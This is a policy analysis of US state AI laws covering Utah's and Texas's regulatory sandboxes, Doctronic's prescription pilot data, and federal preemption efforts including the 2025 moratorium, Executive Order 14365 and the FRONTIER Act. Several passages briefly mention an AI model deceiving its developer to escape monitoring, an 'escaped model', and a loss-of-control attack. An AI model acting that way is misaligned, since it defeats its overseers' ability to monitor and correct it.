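The Utah Office of AI Policy explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the sandbox is open to other fields, but health care has some of the state's strictest rules. Utah added the last three companies in October. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that their products could eventually provide drugs or care plans without human review.

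The list is only modest evidence that lighter rules attract companies. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *ElizaChat* describes ElizaChat as based in Utah, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports the same of Dentacor. Doctronic is a better example, because one of its founders says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company chose Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox". But Doctronic moved only a test there. States regulate medical care where the patient is, so Utah's agreement does not let the company renew prescriptions for people in California.

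#### What Doctronic's test found

Doctronic has published the most detailed results, covering its first five months. The software recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. A doctor reviewed each recommendation before the prescription went out and agreed with 91% of them. A second doctor looked at the case when the first wanted more information, and at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

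For every 1,000 requests, the software recommended 720 renewals. The first doctor approved about 655 of these and the second about 43 more. Neither approved the remaining 22. Of the 280 cases it referred, doctors thought the software had been too cautious in about 87.

The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor because the second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also checked the 655 approved renewals, they would probably have questioned some. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. Utah's agreement with Legion Health requires doctors to agree with that company's software in more than 98% of its first 250 requests. If both companies measure agreement in the same way, Doctronic's software would have failed that test on either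 figure.

Utah originally let Doctronic apply for lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. It now requires 250 for each group of drugs, which is a real improvement but still a small number for finding rare errors. If the software made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be

0.999^250 ≈ 0.78

or 78%. Even a mistake that happened once in 100 renewals would escape notice about 8% of the time. Later stages of review, which cover more prescriptions, will therefore matter more than the first one.

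About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits. In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, complaining that it had learned of the pilot only after the launch. The office continued the pilot and set up a working group with the board.

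Utah could learn much more by comparing patients who use the software with patients who don't. Missed doses are a good outcome to study, because pharmacies already record when people collect their medicine. Since the state limits how many people can use each product, it could run a true experiment by choosing users by lottery from those who apply. Almost no other state AI policy allows this.

#### Texas

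HB 149 created a more generous sandbox in Texas. Under the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, a company can test a system for up to 36 months without a license it would otherwise need, and the state can extend the test for good cause. Officials cannot punish a company for breaking a rule they have waived, but they cannot waive HB 149's own bans, such as the one on intentional discrimination.

The law took effect in January 2026, but there seems to be no public count of companies in the program. GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* describes a separate Texas sandbox for government bodies, so those six agencies are not evidence that light rules attract companies. The article also reports that the state had not yet appointed the AI council that is supposed to advise on the companies' sandbox. Texas must tell its legislature each year how many companies are taking part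 and how their systems performed, which should make the program easier to judge.

### Effects on investment and the cost of compliance

No published study seems to have measured whether a state AI law changed investment, hiring, the number of start-ups or where companies locate. The closest evidence comes from privacy laws.

The economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker (2009) compared hospitals in states with different medical privacy laws. Laws that limited what a hospital could disclose reduced adoption of electronic records by about a quarter, because the records are less useful to hospitals that cannot exchange them. In a 2018 study of genetic tests for cancer risk, they found that laws requiring patients' informed consent reduced testing, while laws giving patients control over further sharing increased it. The details of a privacy law may therefore matter more than whether a state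 has one. States with strict privacy laws may differ in other ways, but hospitals are good subjects for such comparisons because they stay in one state and mostly treat local patients.

Europe's general privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman used difference-in-differences to compare venture capital deals in the European Union and the United States. In the first version of their study (2018), the weekly number of European deals fell by about 18% relative to American ones, and the average deal shrank by about 40%. The study covered only the first few months, when uncertainty about the law was greatest. The estimate could also overstate the law's effect if investors moved money from Europe to America, or understate it because American companies with European users had to obey the law too.

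Spillovers would be an even bigger problem in a study of a state AI law. Investment databases usually list a start-up by its headquarters, but Colorado's original AI law protected Colorado residents. A company in Denver and one in Salt Lake City that both sell nationwide would each have about 2% of their customers in Colorado and owe them the same duties. If the law cut investment in both companies by 5%, difference-in-differences would find no effect. A few huge deals can also outweigh all the others. In 2025, OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, which would dominate any estimate for California that year.

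#### Estimates of compliance costs

Without such studies, people arguing about state laws often rely on projections. In 2019 consultants for California's Department of Justice estimated that companies would initially spend about $55 billion to comply with the state's consumer privacy law. They assumed, among other things, that a covered business with fewer than 20 employees would spend $50,000. The total therefore depends heavily on how many small businesses the law covers and how much they each spend.

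The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that criticized Illinois's face-scanning law, estimated in 2022 that separate privacy laws in all 50 states could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. The foundation receives money from technology companies and favors a single federal law. The estimate is based on every state passing its own law, so it doesn't measure what companies have spent under existing laws.

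Researchers could measure actual compliance spending by asking for budgets from before and after a law takes effect, both from companies it covers and from similar companies it does not. They would have to separate new costs from work the companies already did. For example, a developer that had a safety framework before SB 53 should not count the whole framework as a cost of the law. Companies would also have reason to exaggerate their costs, so invoices from auditors and law firms would be better evidence than a survey.

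### Why leaving California is not enough

SB 53 covers companies based on their revenue and computing power, not their location. A developer in Austin that offers a frontier model to Californians therefore has the same duties as one in San Francisco. Moving its headquarters might lower a developer's taxes or rent, but the developer would still have to provide California with a safety framework and incident reports.

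The Supreme Court has given states considerable room to set conditions for selling in their markets. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although almost all the pork sold there comes from other states. The Court held that a state law is not invalid just because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. Farmers can raise some pigs under California's rules and the rest under other rules, but a frontier AI developer has a much harder time applying different states' rules to a single model.

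Moving might help a developer avoid a state's rules on models it never releases. If a Texas company tested an experimental model only in a Nevada data center, it could argue that California had no authority to ask about the test. California could answer that the company sells other models there and that an escaped model can reach computers in California from anywhere. No court seems to have decided this.

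A developer would have to stop serving Californians to escape SB 53 more completely. If a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold earned 12% of its revenue in California, it would lose about $60 million a year in revenue by leaving the market, compared with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

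## The federal attempt to override state AI laws

A company that cannot escape a state's law by moving can still ask the federal government to override it. Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to block state AI laws. None of these attempts had overridden a state law by early December 2026, although Colorado replaced its AI law while the Justice Department was challenging it. The main bills in Congress have changed from limiting what states may require to setting a national minimum.

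### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states and cities from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The clause set no federal standard to replace those laws. It exempted laws that treat AI like any other technology, and laws with criminal penalties.

Senate Republicans planned to pass the bill through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions with little connection to the budget from such bills, so the Commerce Committee turned the ban into a funding condition. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, states would have had to comply to get money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them.

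The moratorium divided both parties. *What's Next for State AI Regulation* (Cooper, Weaver et al., 2025) lists Democratic Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, Senator Ted Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce among supporters of the moratorium. The Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and Democratic Senator Ed Markey opposed it.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and moved to strike the whole provision. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because by then the moratorium was going to lose and even Cruz voted to remove it. Republican leaders considered putting a similar ban in the annual defense bill that fall but dropped the idea.

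### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), criticizes a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and gives several agencies tasks, most with deadlines.

| Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
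| Justice Department task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Began on January 9; the department has since acted in two cases |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11 | Late; no list seems to have appeared |
| Conditions on leftover BEAD money | March 11 | Late; no conditions seem to have appeared |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on overriding state laws | March 11 | Proposed on July 1, not final by late November |
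| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | No sign of a start |
| Recommendation to Congress | No deadline | Published on March 20 |

The Justice Department created the task force in a memo. The department has joined xAI's lawsuit in Colorado and filed a statement in the Minnesota nudification case, but neither court has ruled on the department's arguments.

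Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that the three tasks due on March 11 were incomplete or unannounced. The missing Commerce list matters most because, under the order, it determines which states should lose money and when the FCC should begin. Without it, a state can't know whether its law puts its funding at risk.

The order may still have discouraged legislators. By July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws that year, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. But Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which could explain four of the missing ten. The order also applied to every state at once, so researchers have no unaffected states to use for comparison. They could instead check whether states with a lot of leftover broadband money passed fewer AI laws than states with little, but nobody seems to have done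 this.

Some of the largest states went ahead with AI laws despite the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois passed its frontier AI law the following summer.

### What a president and federal agencies can override

State AI laws remain enforceable unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them, as the law firm ZwillGen explained in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a week after the order. An executive order directs the president's own officials. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not order Texas courts to follow an international court's ruling, because no statute or treaty gave him that power.

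An agency can override state law only within the powers Congress gave it. The FCC lost a case on this point in 2016, when a federal appeals court rejected its attempt to override laws in North Carolina and Tennessee that limited city-owned broadband, as Cooper and colleagues note. The FCC would find it even harder to justify a rule on AI models, which are not a communications service in the usual sense.

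The FTC relies on its power to stop deceptive business practices. The order told it to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". Its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", according to the FTC's announcement. The FTC used that law as an example, but Colorado had repealed it seven weeks earlier.

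Suppose a state makes a vendor adjust a program that ranks job applicants so that it stops ranking women lower. Under the theory, the vendor then deceives employers who expect the program's most accurate ranking, so it has to break either the state law or the federal law against deception. But the vendor could obey both laws by telling employers about the adjustment. The theory also assumes that the original ranking was "truthful", when it may only have reproduced the choices of biased recruiters.

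The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the commission that it cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and that judging which AI answers are accurate would violate the First Amendment. EPIC also denied that the commission can preempt state AI laws. Even a final policy statement would only express the commission's opinion and would not have the force of law. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the practice of courts deferring to agencies' readings of statutes, so judges must now interpret statutes for themselves.

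Money gives the administration more leverage. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The condition was clear and served road safety, one of the purposes of the money. But Congress set that condition itself. The statute behind BEAD contains no condition about AI, and in July 2025 the Senate voted to remove one from a bill. A state that lost money over its hiring law could also argue that the law has little to do with rural internet access. The order allows for such objections by cutting off funds only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

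### State laws and interstate commerce

The executive order also directed the task force to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not obstruct that trade too much, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

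A state law can violate the dormant Commerce Clause by favoring local companies over those from elsewhere, which courts almost never allow. A law that treats both alike can still fail if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Some companies argued that a state law should also be invalid, in nearly all cases, if its practical effect was to control business in other states.

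In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers in Iowa and elsewhere complained that California's pork law would force them to rebuild their barns to give pigs larger pens. All nine justices rejected a proposed rule against state laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that the rule would have endangered many ordinary state laws, because they also affect how people do business elsewhere.

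The justices split over the *Pike* test. Six thought courts could weigh the burdens of such a law against its benefits, and five thought the farmers had plausibly described a substantial burden. But only four held both views, so the farmers lost 5–4. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who cast a deciding vote, found the burden substantial but did not think judges could weigh money against California voters' moral objections to small pens.

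The decision therefore makes a challenge to an AI law difficult but not hopeless. California's SB 53 does not favor local companies. It is also easier to defend than the pork law because many of the developers it regulates are Californian, while the pork law's costs fell mostly on farmers who could not vote in California. Illinois's frontier law is somewhat more vulnerable because its costs fall mostly on developers based elsewhere. A challenger to either law would have to show a substantial burden, and publishing documents costs much less than rebuilding a barn.

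A real conflict between two states' rules would help a challenger more. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks while Arkansas required straight ones. A driver crossing between the states would have had to change them, and the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule. Gorsuch treated such transport cases as a special group, but an AI developer that had to train its model in two incompatible ways could make a similar argument.

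The Court also left open whether a state can directly regulate transactions that have no connection to it. That could matter for models that a developer tests in another state and never releases. The Justice Department has not yet won a ruling on any of this, and its own claim in Colorado was about equal protection.

### From a three-year ban to a national minimum

Congress can override state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked it to adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trump had promised in his order that the proposal would not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or the states' own use of AI.

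On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use and sell AI.

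Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft contained federal rules. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed outside organizations to assess their safeguards, with fines of up to $1 million a day. It would also have raised the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, from $15 million to $100 million, according to Trahan's office.

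Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call points out that the draft itself did not distinguish this from preempting them. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that the draft's rules also differed from the state laws. A developer would have had to report some incidents that harmed nobody, but the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The Hugging Face attack was not reportable as a loss of control under California's SB 53, but it might have been under the draft. However, the draft omitted the SB 53 category that the attack came closest to meeting.

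Many safety groups opposed the draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said it would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework so far but thought its broad preemption made it harmful on balance.

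Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would have barred "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, reads this as applying only to new state laws. On that reading, California could have kept SB 53 but not added the audits that Governor Newsom's advisers recommended in November. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

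House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

#### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. On November 19, Trahan published a revised plan for the FRONTIER Act with what she calls "floor preemption". The federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

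Two stricter proposals followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government testers inside AI companies. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift".

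Even with this shift, such a bill may not pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto one that leaves states free to go further, since he demanded the opposite in his order. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) argues that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

### What each proposal would remove

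A federal minimum, or floor, lets states set stricter rules, as the federal minimum wage does, while a federal maximum, or ceiling, prevents them from doing so. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within seven days. The table omits California's shorter deadline for emergencies.

| | Deadline under state law | With a federal floor | With a federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
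| California | 15 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| New York (from January 2027) | 3 days | 3 days | 7 days |
| Nevada | None | 7 days | 7 days |

The floor and the ceiling give the same protection in California and Nevada. They differ only in New York, where the ceiling would give developers four more days. A ceiling reduces protection only a little if Congress adopts the strictest state's rule, but a lot if Congress adopts a weak rule or never updates the rule.

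Under a federal floor, it can be unclear which law is stricter. If Congress required audits every two years from all large developers, and a state required them every year but only from the very largest, each law would be stricter in one respect. Somebody would have to decide whether the state's law stays in force, and companies might sue over the decision.

The distinction between developing and using AI is also not always clear. California's AB 2013, on training data, applies when a company offers a system to Californians, but Trahan's office counted it as a law on development and listed it among those the June draft would remove. Minnesota's nudification ban regulates a service, so it looks like a law on use, but it may also affect development. A company that lets people download its model cannot filter what they do with it later, so it may have to train the model not to make such images.

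The next table shows how the main proposals would probably affect one state law from each group. Courts could interpret some of the wording differently.

| State law | 2025 moratorium (House version) | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2355 (labels on AI campaign ads) | Probably blocked | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Minnesota HF 1606 (nudification tools) | Blocked | Probably stays | Stays | Stays |
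| Illinois HB 3773 (AI in employment) | AI-specific parts blocked | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (automated decisions) | Blocked | Mostly stays | Mostly stays | Stays |
| Illinois BIPA (face and fingerprint scans) | Probably stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| California SB 53 (frontier developers) | Blocked | Replaced by federal rules | Stays, but hard to strengthen | Stays where stricter |

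The moratorium would have blocked most of these laws without replacing them. BIPA would probably have survived because it covers fingerprint time clocks whether or not they use AI. The June draft would mainly have affected SB 53. Part of Colorado's law was also in doubt because it requires developers to give information to the companies that use their software.

A federal ceiling on rules for frontier AI would also remove the differences between states that researchers need. A federal floor would let states keep stricter laws, and a federal duty to report incidents would give researchers records from every state, which they now lack.

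### The case for one federal rule

#### Conflicting duties

Supporters of a single federal rule say that companies cannot cope with fifty sets of duties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) makes this argument, promoting the bill as an alternative to a patchwork of state rules.

Two states' AI laws seldom conflict so directly that nobody could obey both. A developer that reports every covered incident within 72 hours will normally meet California's 15-day deadline too. An employer that avoids discriminatory effects, as Illinois requires, will rarely break the Texas ban on intentional discrimination. The frontier laws are especially similar. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that bills in California, New York and Michigan all required developers to publish how they assess risks and secure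 their models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an "emerging consensus" on such frameworks.

Companies do have to repeat work. An employer in both Colorado and California must apply two different tests for whether a score influenced a decision, and a campaign that advertises in several states needs several labels. These burdens are real, but a company can handle them with more paperwork, whereas the truckers in *Bibb* had to change their mudguards at the border.

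#### The cost of compliance

No one knows how much the repeated work costs, since the large published estimates are projections. A hypothetical example shows how the burden depends on the number of states and the company's revenue. Suppose a developer spends $500,000 on a safety framework for one state and $20,000 to adapt it for each additional one. Complying in three states would cost $540,000, and complying in fifty would cost $1.48 million. The fifty-state cost would be less than 0.3% of revenue for the smallest company that SB 53's main duties cover, but it would be ruinous for a start-up with $2 million in revenue.

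The cost argument is therefore much stronger against laws that apply to companies of any size. Trahan's office gave this reason for overriding AB 2013, which applies to small and open-source developers as well as large ones. But Congress could solve that problem by exempting small companies from state laws without also exempting large ones like OpenAI.

#### Large states ruling for everyone

Another complaint is that California ends up governing people who cannot vote there. This is a serious objection to rules on training, because if SB 53 delays a model's release, people in Nevada wait too.

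The complaint is weaker for rules on use, because companies can often limit their response to one state, as xAI did with Grok in Minnesota. The June draft was roughly right to put development under federal control and leave most rules on use to the states. That is an argument for federal rules on frontier models, but not for blocking state rules before federal ones exist.

#### National security

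Testing whether a model can help someone build a bioweapon or attack a power grid may require classified information, which state agencies generally lack. Federal officials also negotiate with other countries. According to Bullock, the Trump administration took these risks more seriously after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In June, Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models.

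California's handling of the Hugging Face attack supports the view that a state office may lack the expertise for this work. But the federal government did not require a report of that attack either. It could also have a strong testing office without overriding state reporting laws. A conflict would arise if a state made developers publish details that could help an attacker, but SB 53 keeps incident reports out of the public record.

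### The case for state power

#### No federal standard yet

The simplest argument for state laws is that Congress has not passed a general alternative. If the moratorium had become law in 2025, it would have blocked SB 53, the first chatbot laws and most of the rules on automated decisions for up to a decade, with no guarantee of federal replacements.

It is less certain how much the public would have lost so far. SB 53 did not require a report of the year's best-known AI incident, and Colorado never enforced its original law. State attorneys general investigated OpenAI mainly under general consumer protection laws, which the moratorium would have left largely intact. The clearest loss would have been Minnesota's limits on Grok, which resulted from an AI-specific law with civil penalties. A ten-year ban would also have prevented states from responding to unforeseen problems, and the Hugging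 Face attack came only a year after the Senate vote.

#### Correcting mistakes

States are supposed to be quicker than Congress to fix bad laws. Their record is mixed:

- Illinois limited damages under BIPA about 18 months after its supreme court allowed a claim for every scan, but 16 years after it passed the law.
- Colorado replaced its law after two years, before anyone could learn whether it worked.
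- New York City has kept its narrow definition of hiring software since 2023, although researchers showed within a year that almost no employers were publishing audits.
- California's officials have recommended closing the gaps in SB 53, but the legislature had not done so by early December 2026.

Illinois and Colorado made their laws easier on companies, while changes that would make laws stricter are still pending. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, but one is plausible because companies have lawyers and lobbyists who quickly notice a costly law, while people whom a weak law fails to protect may never find out. States also did not correct their election deepfake laws before judges blocked them, even though a California senate committee had warned about Section 230.

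Congress is not obviously faster. It passed Section 230 in 1996 and has made only one major exception since, in 2018, for sex trafficking. The June draft's three-year limit was a sensible response to this slowness, because the ban on state laws would have ended automatically unless Congress renewed it. The 2025 moratorium would have lasted more than three times as long.

#### Local enforcement

State officials can pursue cases that federal agencies ignore. Texas sued Meta over face scans, and Massachusetts made a student lender test its software for bias. Federal enforcement also changes with the president, as it did for disparate-impact cases in 2025.

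But having an enforcer nearby does not guarantee enforcement, as the records of New York City's hiring law and Washington's biometric law show.

A single national rule can also have many enforcers. State attorneys general already help enforce the federal law on children's online privacy. The June draft would have let them enforce its safety rules too, and ask to see the confidential reports that developers send to the federal government. A state without a frontier law, such as Alabama, would have gained powers, while California would have kept its right to sue but lost its power to write stricter rules.
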